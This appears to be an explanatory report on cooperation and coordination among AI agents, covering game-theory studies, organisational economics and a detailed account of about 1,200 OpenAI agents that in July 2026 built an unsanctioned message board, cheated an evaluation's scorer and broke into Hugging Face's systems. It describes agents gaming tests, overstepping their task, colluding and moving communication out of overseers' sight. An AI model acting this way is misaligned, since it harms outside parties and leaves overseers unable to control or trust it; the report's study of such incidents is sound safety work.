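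Repeated play encourages cooperation only while players expect further rounds. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the players knew which round would be the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth. In the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate, it never cooperated.

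Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with about 10–20% for people. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned ahead to the end of the game. A partner might not be able to tell the two models apart until there is something to gain from betrayal.

One such partner can be enough to make a group fail. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models from five developers in a game where players must contribute to avert a shared loss. If everyone else contributed exactly a fair share, a single player that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could absorb the shortfall.

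Agents can keep prices high without talking, as Lee's sellers did, but talking gives them more ways to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an earlier study outside markets in which collusion appeared in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents agreed openly to collude, and sometimes one agent privately relaxed the rule. The paper also cites a study in which agents with a private channel formed coalitions that gained at their own team's expense.

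Agents that can talk to each other may still fail to agree on something difficult. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents discussed, wrote and voted on rules for a shared fishery, which in the hardest version could not feed them all. The agents readily drafted enforceable rules that would have saved the group by removing a member, but they almost never passed them.

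### Whether stronger models cooperate more

Affonso's results are the broadest evidence on this question. The 25 models were about equally good at games that only require players to match choices, but they cooperated at rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This fits the distinction between knowing what another agent will do and cooperating with it despite an incentive to defect.

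Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that upgrades its agents might therefore greatly change how they treat their partners. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) likewise found that even closely related versions of a model could produce different group behaviour.

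Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. Affonso tested nine of the most capable models only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, with a single trial for each combination. The other models also played each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% after it had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on which opponents it faced. The paper also reports a total of 51,906 trials, although the two parts of the study should come to about 57,900.

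Some studies find that reasoning makes models more selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single-round game in which it could put money into a fund that doubled it and split it equally among four players. A contributor got back only 50 cents of each dollar, but the group as a whole gained a dollar. Over 100 trials, the model contributed less often the more reasoning steps it took. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models free-rode more, and earned less as a result, even when players could join an institution that punished free-riders.

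Guo's newer results suggest the opposite. Opus 5.5 earned the most in both the orchard and the river game, and its copies split the earnings more equally than most other teams did. One explanation is that a little reasoning is enough to find the gain from defecting, but it takes more to work out what everyone loses when all defect. But GPT-6 Sol, another recent model, cleaned the river less in later trials and let the orchard run out early, so capability alone does not determine whether agents cooperate.

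Collusion does not require great capability, since Lee's cheapest models kept prices close to the monopoly level with almost no reasoning. There is less evidence on exploitation. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated throughout, whereas the more capable Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until it could defect safely. The later model's strategy exploits a partner more effectively, but the Claude models did not develop in the same direction.

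Which models spread may matter as much as how capable they are. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated agents copying whichever strategy earned most. Selfish strategies took over in all three games when groups were large, but cooperation partly survived in two of the games when groups had four members. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* found that copying could favour players who contributed exactly their fair share if there were many small groups, their members mixed at random, and the shared risk was at least moderate. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the size of each group and the second concerns the size of the population from which the groups form.

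### Playing for points

In all these experiments, the researchers decide what each agent stands to gain. Lee's prompt tells the sellers to maximise their firm's profit, so a seller that charges a high price is following its instructions. The apples in Guo's orchard are simulated, so a model that eats the last one gains nothing real. The results are therefore better evidence of how models pursue goals people give them than of whom they would help or betray for their own reasons.

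A model may also recognise the game. Affonso replaced the names of the options with random letters but kept the prisoner's dilemma's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Keppo and colleagues point out that models were trained on texts that include textbook accounts of competition. In Lee's markets, words such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in more than a fifth of the notes that Claude and Gemini wrote. A model that recognises the game might play as the textbook recommends, or as it thinks a considerate assistant should, and act differently in a situation it doesn't recognise. Guo's hidden rules make it harder to rely on a remembered answer, though the agents still described the dilemma in their notes.

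There is evidence on pricing from outside the laboratory. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software to set their prices. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and the research that Lee cites found an increase only after both had adopted the software. Motorists paid more, but the programs were not language models, so the case doesn't show how Claude or Gemini would behave in the same position.

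## What it costs to organise many agents

Robin Hanson has pointed out that agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate quite poorly, because many other things affect how well a group works. Suppose a hundred volunteers are looking for a child lost in a forest. None has a reason to cheat, yet ten may search the same valley while nobody searches the next one, and some may go on searching for hours after the child is safe.

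Computers that share a job have similar trouble, although they have no interests that could conflict. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that teams of language models have the same problems as other distributed systems. Machines act on inconsistent versions of the same data, take time to exchange messages, and wait for the slowest machine to finish. AIs would have these problems even if they all wanted the same thing.

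### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so many people work under a manager when they could sell each piece of their work on the market. He answered that using a market costs something. A publisher that hired a new editor for every chapter would have to find each one, agree on a price and write a contract. If it employed one editor, it would do this only once. But as a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

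Oliver Williamson later studied why large firms lose efficiency. One reason is that part of what managers intend is lost at every level of the hierarchy. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, the sixth level carries out only 53% of the original intention.

Williamson also asked why a large firm cannot run its divisions like independent companies and step in only when that helps. A firm run this way should do at least as well as the separate companies. He answered that head office cannot make a believable promise to stay out the rest of the time, which is the same kind of commitment problem that makes rivals fight. A division manager who expects head office to take the credit or change the bonus scheme has less reason to work hard.

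AI workers that shared their owner's goals would not need bonuses to motivate them. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that a company staffed by AIs aligned with one person would avoid almost all the costs that come from differing values, such as monitoring staff and office politics. He thinks these costs grow faster than the number of employees and eventually stop human companies from growing, so an AI company could become much larger.

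The argument assumes that the AIs share the owner's aims. If each wants to finish its own assignment, rivalry between departments could return, as it did among the three Claude instances that obstructed one another's work on the same software. Part of Coase's limit would also remain, because a manager can put even loyal workers in the wrong place.

### When everyone wants the result

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to get something that all their members want, because whoever acts gives up their own time or money for a benefit that everyone shares.

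Suppose a result is worth 100 in total to a group of *n* members who share it equally, and any one of them can bring it about by giving up 5. A selfish member gets 100/*n* from acting, so acting is worthwhile only if *n* is below 20. In a group of 10, a member who acts gains 10 and gives up 5, though it would rather another member did so. In a group of 1,000, a member would gain only 0.1, so nobody acts, and the group misses out on a net gain of 95.

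An agent that values the group's whole gain weighs that gain, 100, against the 5 it gives up by acting, so it acts whatever the size of the group. Human organisations have to use wages, fines or other private incentives to get the same behaviour.

But now the group has to settle who acts. If all 1,000 agents act because none knows what the others are doing, they spend 5,000 on a result worth 100. Without communicating, each agent could act with a small probability, ideally about 0.3%. Three agents would then act on average, with a 5% chance that nobody does, and the group could expect a net gain of about 80. If the agents agree beforehand that number 1 will act, they gain 95. Sharing an aim removes free riding, but the group still gains 15 from a simple rule about who does what, which is three times the cost of the task.

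### Dividing the work

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits specialisation more than market size does. A larger team lets each member concentrate on a narrower task, but its members must coordinate more.

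Suppose each member of a team of *n* produces 10√*n*, because larger teams can specialise more, but loses *n* to coordination. Net output per member is highest in a team of 25, where each member produces 50 and loses 25. If the loss to coordination is halved to *n*/2, the best team has 100 members. Each member then produces 100 and loses 50, so net output per member doubles, but coordination still uses up half of what each member produces. Easier coordination may therefore lead to much bigger teams without reducing the share of effort that goes into coordinating. A team of AIs that spends most of its time on messages is not necessarily worse at organising than a small human team that spends less of its time on them.

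AIs also have less reason to specialise by skill. People specialise largely because learning takes years. Few surgeons are also tax lawyers, but one model can learn both subjects. However, each instance can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so one that has read a company's contracts may have no room left to read its software. Dividing the work by what each instance has read can therefore still be useful.

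Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains how having several levels can reduce the training an organisation needs. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the others up to specialists. If front-line staff at a help desk solve 900 of 1,000 problems, only the specialists who handle the other 100 need training in rare cases.

Copying removes most of this reason, since every instance can have the specialist's training. But the same logic applies to the cost of running a model. Suppose a small model costs $1 per problem and a large one costs $10. Sending 1,000 problems to the large model costs $10,000. If the small model tries every problem first and passes on the 100 it cannot solve, the total is $2,000, though this works only if the small model can detect its own failures.

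### Links, queues and shared mistakes

Linking every pair among 1,000 agents directly takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links. A tree, in which every agent except the one at the top reports to exactly one other, takes only 999, but messages have to travel further. If each manager has ten agents directly below it, a message between two agents at the bottom may have to cross six links, and each agent that relays it may leave something out.

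Managers can also become bottlenecks. If 100 agents each send a report every hour, and their manager needs a minute to check each one, it can check only 60, so the queue grows by 40 every hour. A faster manager helps, but if its workers are copies of the same model, they become faster too.

A shared message board avoids the long chain of managers, but gives the agents more to read. If 1,000 agents each post one message and read everyone else's, they read 999,000 messages in total.

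Copying therefore removes some of the costs of a human organisation and leaves others in place.

| Cost | Could copying remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Mostly | Starting another copy takes only computing power |
| Training | Mostly | Every copy starts with the same skills, though it must still read about the task |
| Shirking | Partly | Copies work without supervision if they want the group's result |
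| Distrust | Partly | Copies can rely on each other if they share aims and can tell who is a copy |
| Scattered information | No | Each copy knows only what it has read and done |
| Duplicated work | No | Copies tend to choose the same starting point |
| Queues | No | Work still piles up behind any agent that must check or combine it |
| Errors shared by all copies | No, copying makes them worse | A copy is likely to overlook what the original overlooked |

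The last row affects how much a team gains from checking its own work. Suppose five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

### When teams beat a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which date from 2025, and tried four team designs. In the first, the agents worked separately and another agent just put their answers together. In the second, a coordinator handed out and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct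 discussion between agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same overall computing budget.

The table shows how much the best and worst team designs changed the average success rate relative to a single agent. For example, +81% in the first row means that success rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
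| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read news and regulatory material while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these things in turn and often ran out of room before it had covered enough material.

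Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, might take three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used up tokens that a single agent would have used for the task.

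A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task on average. Teams with a coordinator took 28, and teams with both a coordinator and discussion took 44. A curve fitted to these results predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, though this extrapolates from smaller teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams would become less useful on any given task as models improve. But the evidence comes from only six sets of tasks, and some teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time. The interaction that expresses the rule in their statistical model was no longer significant once they corrected for the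 number of effects they had tested. People also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed less than 45% of the time.

### What a message leaves out

Teams do worse on a fixed budget partly because they pass information on in summaries. Tran and Kiela (2026) make this argument mathematically in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. If an agent writes a message using only what it has read, the message cannot contain more information about the right answer than the original text. An ideal reader with the whole text therefore does at least as well as one that sees only the message.

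They tested this on questions that require linking several facts, and gave single agents and teams the same limit on how much text they could use for thinking. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, single agents averaged 41.8% correct and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed to 42.6% against 42.3%.

Real models make imperfect use of the text they are given. With 70% of the text replaced by random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than a single agent. Teams may therefore help when there is so much misleading material that one agent loses track. A single agent's advantage also depends on taking in everything relevant, which is impossible when the archive is large enough.

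Each approach also got some questions right that the other got wrong. On one set of 1,175 questions, this happened 124 times for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and 72 times for the team. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team.

### Knowing whom to listen to

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI teams can make use of their best member. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by how useful each would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind NASA's ranking, and in some runs told the others that this agent was the expert.

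In this and two similar tasks, teams that knew who the expert was still made errors 59% to 82% larger than the expert did alone. The other agents tended to seek a compromise. When the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, for example, one of them proposed moving it up a little. Teams of eight did worse than teams of four or two. According to Pappu and colleagues, earlier research found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is.

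The models in these tasks were small and old, so stronger ones may defer more readily. The researchers also tested teams of larger models with different strengths on five sets of exam-style questions. Without being told which member was best, teams came within two points of the best single model on four sets, but on mathematics they scored 63% and the best single model scored 73.5%. When the researchers told them which member was best suited to each question, teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets, though real teams would rarely have such precise guidance. The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% comes from comparing teams with an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member does.

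The habit of compromising may also make a group of AIs hard for a single bad member to mislead. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results barely suffered. But a group that settles on the middle view may be just as hard for a single well-informed member to correct.

### How errors spread

Teams of agents catch more mistakes when someone checks their work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams that used a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, on average. Teams whose members worked separately made 4.6% more errors than single agents, because nothing stopped a member's mistake from entering the final answer.

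The same study reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are transcript-based estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Checking can also go wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they illustrate how errors spread but not how often they do.

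Such failures can be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents tools for testing agent teams, found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so a human or AI manager may receive a complete and plausible report without learning that the team has failed. It also found that when several AI models were asked to judge why runs had failed, they sometimes disagreed.

### Whether better models will fix this

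In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts from seven popular systems for running teams of agents. Six of the systems had failure rates between 41% and 87%. These rates do not show how much of the failure came from teamwork, because each system faced different tasks and the comparison did not include single agents.

The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types. In an analysis of more than 200 transcripts, 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the system or from agents not following that set-up. This group included repeating completed steps. Another 37% arose between agents, for example when one guessed at an unclear request instead of asking. The remaining 21% came from stopping too early or poor checking.

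Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve these problems, because organisations of very capable people also fail when badly structured. When they changed the roles and structure of one system, ChatDev, its results improved by 15.6%, but it remained unreliable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that AI teams often fail in similar ways to human teams, and can do so more often.

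But the transcripts came from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation, which are now far behind current ones. Some errors, such as repeating a step or misreading instructions, also occur when an agent works alone, and newer models probably make them less often. Problems such as two agents doing the same work, or a manager having too many reports to check, depend less on how capable each agent is. More capable agents might still solve them by designing a better organisation, as people do when they split up an overloaded department.

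Fixed-budget comparisons, which give one agent and several agents the same total amount of computing, also leave out the main reason to use many agents. A group with 1,000 computers has far more computing available than any single agent, and it can work on many things at once. Even if coordination wasted 90% of its effort, the group would do as much useful work as 100 agents that wasted none, provided the job could be split up.

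## How 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026

Most of the teams in those experiments had fewer than ten agents, and researchers chose their structure. In July 2026, a far larger group of OpenAI agents organised itself during testing. The agents cheated on a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to post messages to one another and developed a division of labour that nobody had planned.

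*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

### A problem they had in common

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one task from a set of 898. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to complete as instructed. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

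An agent with an impossible task could pass only by getting the automated scorer to accept something other than a solution. A general method for doing this would work for many tasks, so agents with different tasks were looking for the same method. One agent passing didn't stop another from passing, so even if each agent wanted only its own pass, they had nothing to compete over, unlike two instances that both need the only available computer.

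Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents leaving the searching to others, though the theory of free riding predicts it. Most agents shared what they found and joined whatever project was under way. Agents did prefer work that would also help with their own task, and a small fraction stayed focused on that task.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

On the evening of July 8, an agent posted a request for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11.

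The founder of the board did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. When others began to post, it underestimated its own influence and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Copies with similar problems were searching the same places, so they could find each other without arranging to meet.

Their similarity also seems to have made communication easier. Agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have shared the missing context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

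The investigators sorted most of the messages from July 7 to 13 by type, counting each file once even if the agents had split it into several pieces.

| Type of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about one in twenty messages on the board was an explicit attempt to coordinate. The sorting relied mainly on how each message began, so it would have missed an instruction inside a reply. Still, the agents evidently used the board mostly to share information and ask for help.

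### How a coordinator emerged

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The new agent soon decided to delegate the work and began assigning parts of several large projects to other agents.

It sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

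Agents delegated some work through several levels. The main coordinator would put a long-running agent in charge of recruitment, and the recruiter would look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run a risky experiment. This resembles a human hierarchy, but agents other than the main coordinator gave about nine in ten assignments. The group had many overlapping teams, some of which formed without the main coordinator.

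The coordinator had no formal authority, but it had more time than most agents and a head start from the founder's notes. Other agents may have treated its requests as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments readily.

Leadership changed with the work. The original coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents led it, including one whose breakthrough had opened the way for the rest. About 700 agents eventually took part. Participation among those on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in, much as more people join a revolt once it looks likely to succeed.

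At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity on the board fell sharply. Many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents, so the drop in activity does not show that the group depended on its coordinators.

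### Rules for shared work

As the projects grew, agents began to interfere with one another, and they developed a few conventions to prevent it. The agent responsible for a file or project was called its owner. Agents used a hold to ask everyone else to wait before changing something, and a veto to block a proposed action.

In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not answering. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The agent looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When the owner came back, it thanked the agent and held off on its own changes.

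A veto could also restrain the group. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but worried that this might be improper and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that the email would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. The second agent was apparently the one that had earlier found the login details used to get into Hugging Face, so it didn't apply its scruples consistently.

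New conventions did not always catch on. When the main list of messages became too long, one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, seemingly unaware of the first attempt. This time a few agents used the mailbox, others copied the arrangement, and the mailboxes eventually held more than 19,000 messages. A mailbox is useful only if other agents know to look there and expect a reply, so somebody has to persuade the first few to try it.

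The agents also had no reliable way to tell who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that should not have happened. Within about half an hour, agents began signing important messages. Each signer posted a public key, which others could use to check its signatures, and kept the matching private key secret. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages.

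A signature showed that a message came from the agent that had first posted the key, but not that this agent was who it claimed to be. Signatures also helped only if other agents checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signing also didn't make agents respect a hold. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that complained or pleaded when others ignored the rules, but they describe no penalties.

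### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the group's projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's chance of passing or end its run. One agent agreed to a test that might crash it beyond recovery and said it would report back, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning everybody not to repeat the test. In another project, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, shortly before a warning that an experiment seemed to be disabling the volunteers.

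Other agents hesitated and then gave in to pressure. One had promised to take part in an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent noted that it did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large budget left also doubted whether to end its run for the team, until others persuaded it that it had almost no prospects left.

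Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to see, so they thought they were giving up very little. But even a very small sacrifice is evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about its own pass. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. Volunteering would add three passes among the other agents on average and lose 0.02 of the agent's own. An agent would volunteer if it valued every pass, but not if it valued only its own.

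Obedience could also explain some of this behaviour. The agent that tried to delay had earlier reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective." A model trained to carry out assignments might give up its own task because another agent told it to, without caring what happened to the other agents.

Not every agent was willing to risk its own task. One agent was the first to propose a kind of risky experiment that several others then tried. It prepared to run one itself, but concluded that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit and removed its preparations minutes before submitting its work.

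Concern for other agents was also a less common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face than interest in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had been assigned the work by another agent or were dividing it up, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

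### What went wrong

By July 13, the group had not reached its main goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and much of that effort was probably unnecessary. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

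Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on an obstacle that did not exist. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it couldn't tell the others how it had done. The agents had also read the same paper and reasoned about it in much the same way, and adding more of them did little to correct the mistake.

They also got in each other's way. The main coordinator complained of too much duplicated work. One agent kept to a hold but noticed that many others were ignoring it. Another proposed a risky action and invited vetoes, but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead, so hardly anybody could have read the message in time. A third asked the others to wait, then found that someone had overwritten its work anyway.

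The agents also spread bad information. Several set off false alarms while testing their own equipment and apologised to the board. Others tried to predict when their computers would next restart. One had very little evidence for its prediction but told a whole team to prepare, and the restart did not come at the predicted time. Other agents soon pointed out the mistake, but a later prediction, also wrong, led some to rush their experiments.

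Despite these failures, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, when an experiment ended the run of the agent that tried it, other agents could still learn from the result. But the investigators find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Nobody ran a smaller team for comparison, so the incident can't show whether 1,200 agents worked more efficiently than fewer would have.

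### How many agents declined

Accounts of the incident give very different impressions of how many agents refused to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that clearly refused: it recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. A second agent limited what it was willing to do but kept using access it should not have had.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the episode, counts at least twenty agents that questioned whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. Such doubts did not necessarily lead agents to decline. Agents in the investigators' sample often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and then joined anyway, in one case because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

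Agents that did not join the attack did not necessarily refuse to. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined, but many of them were probably not on the board during the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, leaving at most 53 that did not. Some of those may have been busy with other work or have stopped running.

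One refusal is confirmed, and the number of others is unknown. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended, so they could easily have missed some. A separate search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them tried, and an agent that refuses quietly does little to restrain the others.

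### Why cooperation was unusually easy

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The attack is therefore some evidence of cooperation between two models, but not between models from different developers.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another without permission. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally learned to collaborate through such improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more frequent. The agents that organised themselves in July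 had therefore already practised some of the necessary habits, although nobody had planned the organisation.

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work on a task. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never took part. The 1,200 that did were mainly those that had a hard or impossible task and kept looking for a way around it, so they were not a typical sample.

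The OpenAI agents may have cooperated mainly because they had so little to fight over. They were sharing information, which an agent can give away and still use. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, failed to preserve an orchard in which every apple one agent ate was lost to the others. If the scorer had passed only the first ten OpenAI agents, each would have had a reason to hide its discoveries or mislead the rest. The incident offers no evidence about whether they would have done so.

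The agents also faced little resistance from people. An internal alert on June 27 led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test, but the staff decided they did not need to stop the run. In July, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A group of agents would find it harder to work together if people were reading its messages and removing its members.

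OpenAI's products also run under different conditions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product. This is the company's own finding, and it does not show whether such agents would be less willing to cooperate with each other.

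### How far to trust the account

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they had too few transcripts to judge how sophisticated the coordination was. The 285 or so transcripts they used on the second visit covered only around 30% of the attack-related activity. The final set of about 1,300 was much more complete, and they could trace nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in it.

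The larger set also led the investigators to correct a mistake. They had thought that a recurring term on the board referred to a phase of one of the projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the main coordinator. Their account of how the group organised itself therefore changed a great deal within two weeks.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agents it read about. Wijk calls the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but are not confident they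 would have noticed.

These problems affect the stories of sacrifice and teamwork more than the counts of messages, keys and signatures, which come from fixed rules applied to the board's contents. The stories depend more on what the AI analysts selected and how they summarised it, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the result may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could study. They concentrated on the week from July 7 to 13 and could not run experiments on the main model. Their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's own report covers some of the training history, but no outside group has had enough access to check it.

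### Whether the agents formed a society

The report led several commentators to describe the agents as a collective or a small society. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, saying that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" living in its infrastructure. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts above their own goals, to the point of what he called "rational sacrifice". Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

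The comparison with a society fits the agents' division of labour and their conventions, some of which they invented, taught each other and revised within days. It fits less well for the hardest tasks of human societies, since the agents had no scarce goods to share out and no way to punish a member that broke the rules. By their own estimate, the agents often lost little through their sacrifices, which also makes Hall's examples weaker evidence of loyalty than they first appear.

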